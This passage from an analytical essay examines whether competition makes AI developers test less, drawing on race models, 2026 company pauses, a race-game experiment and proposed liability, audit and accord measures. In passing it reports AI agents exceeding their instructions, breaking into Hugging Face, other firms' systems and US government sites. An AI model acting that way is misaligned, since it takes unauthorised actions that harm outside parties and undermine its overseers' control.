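where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 percent a month, in three parts:

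- Discounting contributes 0.25 points, because profits are worth more if they come sooner.
- The hazard externality contributes 0.50 points, because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds for the whole industry.
- The contest contributes 7.5 points, because arriving earlier improves the odds of winning the prize.

A common rule that set the same research share for all three laboratories would account for the full hazard, and no laboratory could gain on the others. The required share would be only 0.25 percent. The table shows what happens in Gan's model when each force is removed. The length of the takeoff without the externality was calculated from his formula.

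| | Share of computing spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest seems to explain most of the danger, but its share depends on whether one removes it before or after the externality. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the hazard responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed.

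Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability and chose κ to produce that share, so the 7.5 points are not an estimate from the behaviour of real companies. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The contest's contribution is therefore whatever discounting and the externality do not explain, given the assumed speed and danger.

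If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a racing laboratory requires only 1.7 percent a month. Removing the contest then closes 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, an average of 44 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed speed, probably because another month of delay then removes less than 0.75 percent, so discounting and the externality are already enough to make laboratories go faster than that speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophe, though not specifically for a full-speed takeoff. If laboratories believe something similar, a fierce contest isn't needed to explain why they hurry.

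The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because the disadvantage of spending extra time at each dangerous level is then too great. With a takeoff of 36 months, the results change little, and the average share for the contest rises to 69 percent.

The common rule may not be best for society because it maximises only the laboratories' final value. Leaving out outsiders' losses from a catastrophe makes the rule too fast, while leaving out users' losses from waiting for better AI makes it too slow. An almost complete halt to capability research might look less attractive if the model included the medicines or other benefits that the halt would delay.

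More competitors usually increase the danger in these models. In Gan's model, each laboratory spends 11 percent of its computing power on capability when there are two laboratories, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the maximum allowed, when there are four. This assumes that an extra laboratory adds no hazard if all laboratories divide their computing power the same way as before. If each one brings its own hazard, individual laboratories may slow down as more join, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Armstrong and colleagues also find that extra teams raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, because the winner of a large group is then likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to neglect safety.

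### What changes from the software games

The table compares the models on the points that matter most for timing.

| Model | Who bears the loss from a failure | What a rival can do afterwards | Effect of seeing the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software release game | The vendor that released the program | Release its own program and take the market | Little change to the first release in the example, but a later second one |
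| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team | Nothing | Knowing capabilities in advance usually raises the risk |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Both firms | Nothing | Firms can respond to a stop by stopping |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Both firms | Nothing | Firms can sustain pacing at more levels of danger |
| Gan | Every laboratory | Nothing | None, because each research share is fixed |

In the software models, a firm had several reasons to wait that disappear when failure ends the game for everyone. In the technology-adoption example, the second firm could wait and learn from the first one's mistake, but it can't do that if the mistake is a disaster for both. Waiting can then help only by making the disaster less likely, and it may not do so if the other firms don't wait too.

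In the software game, each vendor bears the losses from its own faults, so raising those losses gives it a reason to test for longer whatever its rival does. In models of AI races where firms share the hazard, raising the losses from failure may have no effect on a firm that expects its rival to race. The effect depends on what firms expect of each other, so the outcome is harder to predict from the losses alone.

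### One hazard or several?

All these models assume a single kind of disaster that ends every firm's profits, but most AI failures so far have been much smaller. OpenAI lost time and reputation over its breach of the Medicare portal, while its rivals carried on as before and may have gained customers. The software game describes such a failure better than a race to catastrophe does. A developer choosing a release date faces both kinds of risk. It has reason to test for longer if it fears an ordinary failure, but may release sooner if it fears that a rival will cause a catastrophe anyway.

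Smaller disasters might also change how firms behave if firms are uncertain how large the danger is. A serious accident could convince them that the hazard is higher than they thought, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* a higher hazard can make pacing possible. Tan argues that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the prize for winning remains. That follows if everyone already knows how large the danger is.

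Firms may also disagree about the danger. In the case with g = 0.5, pacing needs a hazard of at least 0.5. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4, the second would rather race than pace, and the first can't stop it by slowing down. One optimistic firm can therefore prevent pacing, even if its rival is right about the risk.

The source of the danger matters just as much. In *Racing to Ruin*, danger comes only from advancing, while in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it comes from capabilities that firms already have. Gan gives both kinds equal weight. He shows that if safety research makes no progress during a delay, slowing down increases the total risk, because people spend longer exposed to dangerous systems. Laboratories would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The case for delay in his model depends on how much safety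 research achieves in the extra time, which he also sets by assumption.

Finally, the models in the two papers by Fudenberg and Koh include only the danger from the most advanced firm, so a leader that pauses on the safety threshold is safe while its rival catches up. If the follower's models are also dangerous, perhaps because its safeguards are weaker, pausing would protect the leader less, and it would have less reason to slow down first.

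## Do frontier AI developers test less because of rivals?

In theoretical models of AI races, developers hurry because they expect their rivals to. It is harder to tell whether real companies do the same. The evidence comes from companies' safety policies and their accounts of their own delays, and from journalists' reports of what employees say, often anonymously. But nobody can observe how long a company would have tested a model if it had no rivals, so even when there is good evidence that a company hurried, researchers usually have to infer why.

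### Reports of shorter testing

OpenAI has faced the most specific accusations. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that members of its safety team had felt pressure to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week, to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. According to the report, OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, and OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before the conference opened.

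The first report is evidence of haste, and the second attributes the haste to a rival. Both rely on insiders' accounts. A fixed launch date can leave too little time for testing even at a company without rivals, although here the rival's event seems to have helped determine the date.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, instead of the months they once had. The company had tested GPT-4 for six months. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to keep up with competitors, while OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

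OpenAI's explanation could be right, because a shorter test can be as thorough as a longer one. In the linear example, doubling the detection rate moves the best release date from 38.7 to 25.1 and still halves the faults left at release. Distinguishing better tests from hasty ones would require knowing how many problems testers were still finding when the company stopped testing.

### Policies that mention rivals

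Company policies are clearer evidence that rivals matter, because some mention rivals directly. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's.

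There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards would stop 100 attacks a year. If 80 of the attackers could use a rival's unprotected model instead, the safeguards would stop only 20 attacks but cost OpenAI just as much. But other developers can make the same argument, and if each one stays only slightly more protective than the least careful company, standards can still fall a long way.

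In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It made the change in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones.

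This resembles Tan's argument that restraint achieves little if rivals don't respond to it. The revised policy still calls for Anthropic to delay when it has a lead. The delay lasts until the company can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead, so the policy requires less delay when rivals are closer.

Both policies therefore show that the companies are willing to let rivals' behaviour affect their precautions, but not that either company has shortened a test. If OpenAI uses its clause, outsiders should find out, because it has promised to announce the adjustment.

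### What OpenAI paused in 2026

Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that rivals do not make frontier AI developers test less, because companies repeatedly held back work while their rivals were close behind. One early case is ambiguous because OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the US government's request, and it is unclear what the company would have done on its own.

After its models broke into Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI chose on its own to stop some models from running in its research systems if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it determined that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed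 the administration of its plan to delay the release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The pause covered the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that this run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

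OpenAI paused training a second time on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first pause to July, so it had begun before the August announcement. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

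Three days later, OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company needed to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming frontier training with stronger containment.

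| What OpenAI held back | When | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | From July, after the Hugging Face breach | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Longer than two weeks |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Delay announced by 7 August; released by 11 September | At most five weeks after the announcement |
| Training of its latest models | From 25 September | About four weeks at most, if training had resumed by 23 October |
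| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Delay announced on 28 September | Not announced at the time |

OpenAI says that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. A company that cared only about staying ahead would probably not have accepted both unless it expected another incident to set it back more.

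But the pauses don't show that OpenAI had tested enough beforehand. Both came after its agents had taken unauthorised actions outside the company. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every training and test run in which models used tools. A developer that takes too few precautions but reacts quickly to accidents would have the same record. OpenAI could also pause training for two weeks and still give testers only a few days with the next model.

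OpenAI seems to have preferred not to slow down alone. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Two weeks later, the company paused without them. Competition evidently did not prevent a pause of a few weeks, though it may have shortened the pause.

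Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published the day after OpenAI described its first pause, reported that Anthropic saw no need to follow because it believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some advanced training. OpenAI's restraint may have encouraged Anthropic's, as can happen between firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models. It is equally possible that the two companies reacted separately to similar incidents, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests.

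### Doubts inside the companies

Some employees think that longer testing would not make new models safe enough to release. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Many employees no longer believed that this was possible. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

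If this is accurate, both companies are holding back products they could sell, despite strong competition. The same people also feared that executives would put profit before safety. These claims are compatible, because employees might expect their companies to hold a model back for some months and then give in to commercial pressure. However, the sources were anonymous, and people who are worried about a model may be more willing to talk to a journalist than people who aren't.

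OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and also that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that withholds a model from the public loses sales, but it may not fall behind its rivals if its employees use the model to build the next one. Delaying internal use as well would therefore hurt the company's competitive position more than delaying only the public release.

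Competition for staff may also favour caution. *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the resignation of an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, who argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

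Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", though he also writes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He heads a company that benefits from his account of recruitment, and he gives no figures. But the mechanism is plausible where a few hundred researchers are hard to replace. More rivals could then lead to more testing, if researchers can see how carefully each company tests and can find work elsewhere.

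### Anthropic's six weeks

In his essay published on 30 November, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic delayed it mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

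That makes the six-week delay stronger evidence of voluntary restraint than a pause after an accident would be. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could use up nearly half of it. He said the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, so the same delay would use up a smaller share of it.

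The delay also fits the reasoning behind the February policy. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested figures to explain why Anthropic would slow down but not stop: an 80 percent chance that AI goes well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. With these figures, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome, but a short delay could raise it. A delay that raised the 80 percent to 82 would be worthwhile if it added less than about a 9 percent chance of losing the lead to a less careful rival. On this reasoning, closer rivals make delay harder to justify even for a company that cares only about safety.

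The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while testing continued. The company also held back the public release of some new models because the software that detects misuse was not yet good enough for them. Over several months it moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring, and it plans to move more than 100 others.

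Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety research during that time. Anthropic will probably lose little by waiting, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

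### Could a delay be good business?

Critics suspect the companies have other reasons to slow down. Tangermann cites the journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols, who argues that large American companies may hope a slowdown will stop lesser rivals from catching up, and that slowing down could save OpenAI money on research. He also cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who thinks the industry and the press may have exaggerated the danger of the recent hacks.

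A shortage of computing power could be a more specific motive for pausing. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had left it short of capacity. A company short of capacity loses less by pausing a training run, since it may be able to use some of the computers to serve customers instead. In terms of the release models, its delay cost is temporarily low. Even a sincere safety pause would then be more likely when computing power is scarce.

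凤凰网 lists similar accusations against Anthropic. Some users said its proposals were like walking through a gate, locking it and telling everyone else they are free to follow. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of writing draft rules that would burden much smaller developers. These accusations concern Anthropic's lobbying, though. Rules that bind every developer can protect a leader, but a delay by Anthropic alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

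A stronger objection is that nobody outside Anthropic knows what it would have done otherwise. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay barely slowed its work. A third replied that an employee would probably speak out about such a deception. That is somewhat reassuring, but only if employees knew the original schedule.

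The timing of the announcement can support either view. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Hendricks and Singhal found that investors tend to punish announced delays, which would have been a reason to keep quiet. But Anthropic had not promised customers a date for this model, and investors may have liked the prospect of fewer accidents.

The commercial explanation best fits joint slowdowns and pauses when computing power is short. It fits less well with OpenAI's spending on monitoring or Anthropic's limits on its own use of a finished model. The companies probably have mixed motives, which is not necessarily a problem, since a company is more likely to keep up a precaution that also suits its business.

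### A race game with people

Because researchers can't separate these motives using the companies' own records, they have tried to study racing in controlled experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a game in which each player chose Safe or Unsafe development every round. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so the players didn't know which round would be the last.

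*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the game with language models, gives the game's payoffs in full. In each round the players share a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and a player who chooses Safe loses 1 for precautions. The player in each row therefore receives the following payoffs.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
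| Player chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The player who is ahead at the end also wins a prize of 100, or 50 each if they tie. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from earlier rounds. The probability of this is

q = p × (number of Unsafe rounds)/(total number of rounds),

where p is the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds with a maximum of 60 percent would have a 40 percent chance of losing everything. The loser of the race gets no prize but never faces a setback.

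Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how safely people played between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, the comparison they had planned in advance. They had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. People's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice between gambles, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe. Players chose it frequently in every group, including the 90 percent group.

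The payoffs help explain this. The next table gives a player's expected earnings, calculated from the game's rules, over nine rounds (the average length of a race) against a rival who always chooses Safe.

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

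One Unsafe choice can break the tie and win the whole prize, and it adds at most 10 percentage points of risk. Some Unsafe play is therefore worthwhile in every group, although always choosing Unsafe is a mistake when the maximum risk is high. A rival can respond by choosing Unsafe too, so this is another race in which each player gains by moving slightly ahead of the other.

After their planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round onwards. The rival's last move was the most reliable predictor. In their fullest models, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

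The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.3. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant in an analysis without first-round choices (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival had chosen Safe, the coefficients imply that each step behind slightly lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice.

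Fernández Domingos and Han describe the pattern as consistent with a fear of falling behind, but a player without that fear would behave in much the same way. Losers never face a setback, so a player with no hope of winning earns an extra 1.4 each round by choosing Unsafe and risks nothing. A player with a comfortable lead can choose Safe to lower the chance of losing the prize. Weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model neglect safety for a similar reason. A real developer that falls behind can still be hurt by a failure, because it would have to deal with the victims and might lose its remaining customers, so its incentive to take risks is probably weaker than in the game.

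The rival's influence is also difficult to interpret because the researchers did not assign Unsafe moves at random, and each player's moves partly reflected what the other had done before. A player might have been retaliating, trying to keep up, or learning from the rival that Unsafe play was acceptable. Companies may respond to each other in all these ways, but each response would probably need a different remedy.

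The experiment's main limitation is that everyone in it had exactly one rival. It shows how people behave in a race, but it can't show how much less safely they behave because of the race, since no group developed alone. The company record has the same gap, because every frontier developer has close rivals and none has published what it would do without them. In Hill and Stein's survey, some biologists imagined a rival and others did not. Running the same survey with people who test frontier models would be cheap, and it would address the question more directly than the experiment or the company record does.

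The experiment also can't test whether people would race towards a disaster that would ruin both players, because in this game, as in a software release game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk.

### The same game with language models

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game in August 2026 and compared their play with the published results for people. The models' play was less varied than people's and tended towards extreme policies. Two models that chose Unsafe about equally often overall could respond quite differently to risk, to a rival's last move and to being behind.

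It is not clear how well the models understood the game. Before interpreting their choices, Pham and colleagues asked them 41 short questions about the rules, the payoffs and the state of the race. Models could answer questions about the rules well and still get the state of the race or their expected earnings wrong. Giving them correct arithmetic, or changing the labels they used for their answers, could change their later choices in the same game. A researcher who used models in place of people could easily mistake an effect of wording for a response to competition.

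The study also included races with three, four and five players, which could in principle show whether more rivals mean more risk. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the patterns differed between models. Even a steady rise would have been hard to interpret, because adding players also lowered the payoff when everyone chose Safe. The benefit in each round stayed at 4 however many players shared it, so if everyone chose Safe, each player earned 1 per round in a two-player race, earned nothing in a four-player race, and lost 0.2 in a five-player race.

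## What would weaken the pressure to release early?

A developer's best release date depends on what failures cost it, what delay costs it and what it expects its rivals to do. Anyone who wants developers to test for longer has to change at least one of these. In 2026, governments and AI companies proposed measures that would affect each of them.

### Making the developer pay for failures

Liability makes the developer pay a larger share of the cost of field failures. In the linear example, the developer releases at 38.7. If each field failure costs outsiders 120, the social optimum is 62.4. A developer that had to pay for all of that harm would release at 68.0, slightly too late, because it would still ignore what users lose by waiting.

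Amodei favours a rule based on fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. Suppose a court treats any release before 62.4 as careless, and a developer that waits until then owes outsiders nothing. The table compares the two rules when victims can trace only some failures to the developer.

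| Share of failures traced | Release time if the developer pays for all traced harm | Release time if it pays only after a careless release |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| 10% | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| 25% | 51.8 | 62.4 |
| 50% | 59.1 | 62.4 |
| 100% | 68.0 | 62.4 |

Under a fault-based rule, a developer that waits until time 62.4 to release is free from all liability. Waiting that long costs it about 55, so it will wait if victims can trace about a fifth of failures. The rule therefore works even when tracing is poor, but only if the court knows how much testing is enough. If the court set the standard at 50, the developer would stop testing at 50.

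Amodei also says that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that liability alone can't ensure safety. The models support his second point. Doubling the cost of a field failure hardly changed the release dates in Saito and Dohi's game, and in *I Don't "Recall"* more damaging recalls can even make firms rush.

Liability is weakest against a catastrophe, because a ruined company can't pay. Compulsory insurance could help by charging the company before it deploys. In the simple race game from earlier, where deploying now brings a 20 percent chance of disaster, a firm whose rival deploys is 40 better off deploying too than waiting. Suppose each firm must first insure outsiders against losses of 500, and each is equally likely to cause the disaster. A fair premium is then 50, so the firm would rather wait. But if insurers estimate the chance of disaster at only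 10 percent, the premium is 25 and the firm deploys. Insurers would have no record of past catastrophes to base that estimate on.

### A minimum wait

A minimum testing period for all developers stops them from getting ahead by testing less. In an earlier example, whichever of two developers released second lost 30 in sales. If each can see when the other releases, each tries to release just before the other, which brings the first release forward to about 41.4 and leaves each with a total cost of about 282. If a law forbids release before 60, both release at 60, and each has a cost of about 268 if they split the lost sales equally. Both are better off, and their products have 0.9 faults at release, compared with 2.8 in the first product released without the law.

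The minimum also lowers the cost of another unit of testing from c1 + d to c1, because a developer that has to wait anyway loses the same sales whether or not it tests.

However, these developers release together only because they started testing together. If one starts testing five units earlier, it can release five units earlier, so both have a reason to rush the work that comes before testing. Gan similarly argues that if everyone complies equally with rules on research, they still arrive in the same order, and a secret head start still helps.

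Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would restrict capability research with a much more capable model, but not the model's public release. 凤凰网 reports that regulators could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people taking part in the process or understanding it.

In the release models, the wait would mainly reduce the cost of delay, because having one lead would help a company less in gaining the next. But the company that finishes training first would also finish waiting first. Inspectors would also have to distinguish safety research, which the proposal allows, from capability research, even though some work serves both purposes.

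The White House plans to vet frontier models before their wide release. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes this as one of the measures that could in effect slow development. If every model must pass the same review, no developer can gain by skipping the required tests. But a review before wide release may come too late for harm that begins inside the company, as the breach of the Australian Medicare portal did.

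The government's own view of competition could also weaken the review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that President Trump revived a policy he had ended 17 months earlier. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the administration's 2025 action plan described a race for "global dominance" in AI, mainly against China. A government that still believes it is in such a race has a reason to approve models quickly.

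### What should rivals be able to see?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry. Siegler reports that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. Common tests would stop a developer from saving time by choosing easier ones.

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants government agencies or licensed organisations to carry out mandatory tests, and independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside each company. Anthropic has already given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but can't veto the reports.

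The effect of such reports depends on what rivals learn from them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing who is ahead usually raises the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's, seeing whether a rival has stopped or cheated usually encourages restraint. The most useful report might therefore confirm that a developer is keeping its commitments without revealing how capable its models are.

That would be difficult under OpenAI's plan, which relies on a shared measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). 凤凰网 gives figures published by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on a logarithmic scale: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. If every company published its score, each could check that the others were staying within a limit, but each would also learn how far behind it was. Perplexity mainly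 tracks pretraining, so a company might make a model more capable through later training without changing the score much.

Evaluators also need access to the models. PPC Land cites a CNBC report that Anthropic told the European Commission it needed the US government's permission to share its Mythos model. An international testing system would depend on governments that may see the same models as a national advantage.

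Incident reports are less likely than capability scores to provoke a race. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common reporting protocols, which would help companies learn from each other's failures and could make liability more effective by helping victims trace harm to its source.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can promise to wait as long as its rivals wait too. Suppose that each firm in the simple race game loses 100 in a disaster. If both firms wait, each expects 42.5. A firm that secretly deploys while the other waits expects 60, so a promise alone is not enough. But if the other firm notices in time and deploys as well, the first firm expects 20. The agreement therefore holds if the chance of being noticed in time is at least 44 percent.

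A penalty of more than 17.5 for deploying early would also make the agreement hold. To stop a firm that expects its rival to deploy early, the penalty would have to exceed 40. Conditional promises can't stop such a firm, because they allow both firms to deploy early if each expects the other to.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published it on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal's two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before its models pass each threshold.

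OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". The limit it proposes would move over time, which resembles the rising safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. However, Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what the consequence would be for breaking the rules. Without these details, a company has little reason to believe its rivals will comply.

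The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, has a similar weakness. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so they could keep every promise and still race each other to release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

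In Gan's model, a common rule is much less effective if some laboratories don't sign it. If one of three laboratories slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Rivals may even respond to slight restraint by speeding up if the prize for winning is small compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps.

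### The White House Accord

Google and Meta did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
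- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results and makes sure the company fixes problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, but it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

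Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race in his model, because it doesn't limit speed and each laboratory still gains as much by going faster. Audits could still lower the risk by making laboratories do more safety work, but the laboratories would offset part of the gain by racing faster. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing laboratories would raise the share spent on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, or to about 4 percent if a common rule also limited capability research. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel roughly 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

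This verdict is convincing about the accord's direct effect on speed, but the model holds research shares fixed, so it leaves out a possible indirect effect. Auditors and regular meetings might show companies whether their rivals are holding back, which could help sustain restraint. However, the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn little.

In Gan's model, the race would also slow if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would have to take into account the full hazard its research added. He acknowledges that real releases come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals. Published findings could also help people who want to misuse AI.

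### The case against common limits

A national law would not bind developers in other countries. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months, so one 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of it. Each much more capable model would bring another wait, although researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. Amodei therefore combines his proposals with export controls on chips and efforts to coordinate with China on safety. The two may conflict, since China has less reason to cooperate on slowing down if it expects the controls to keep it behind.

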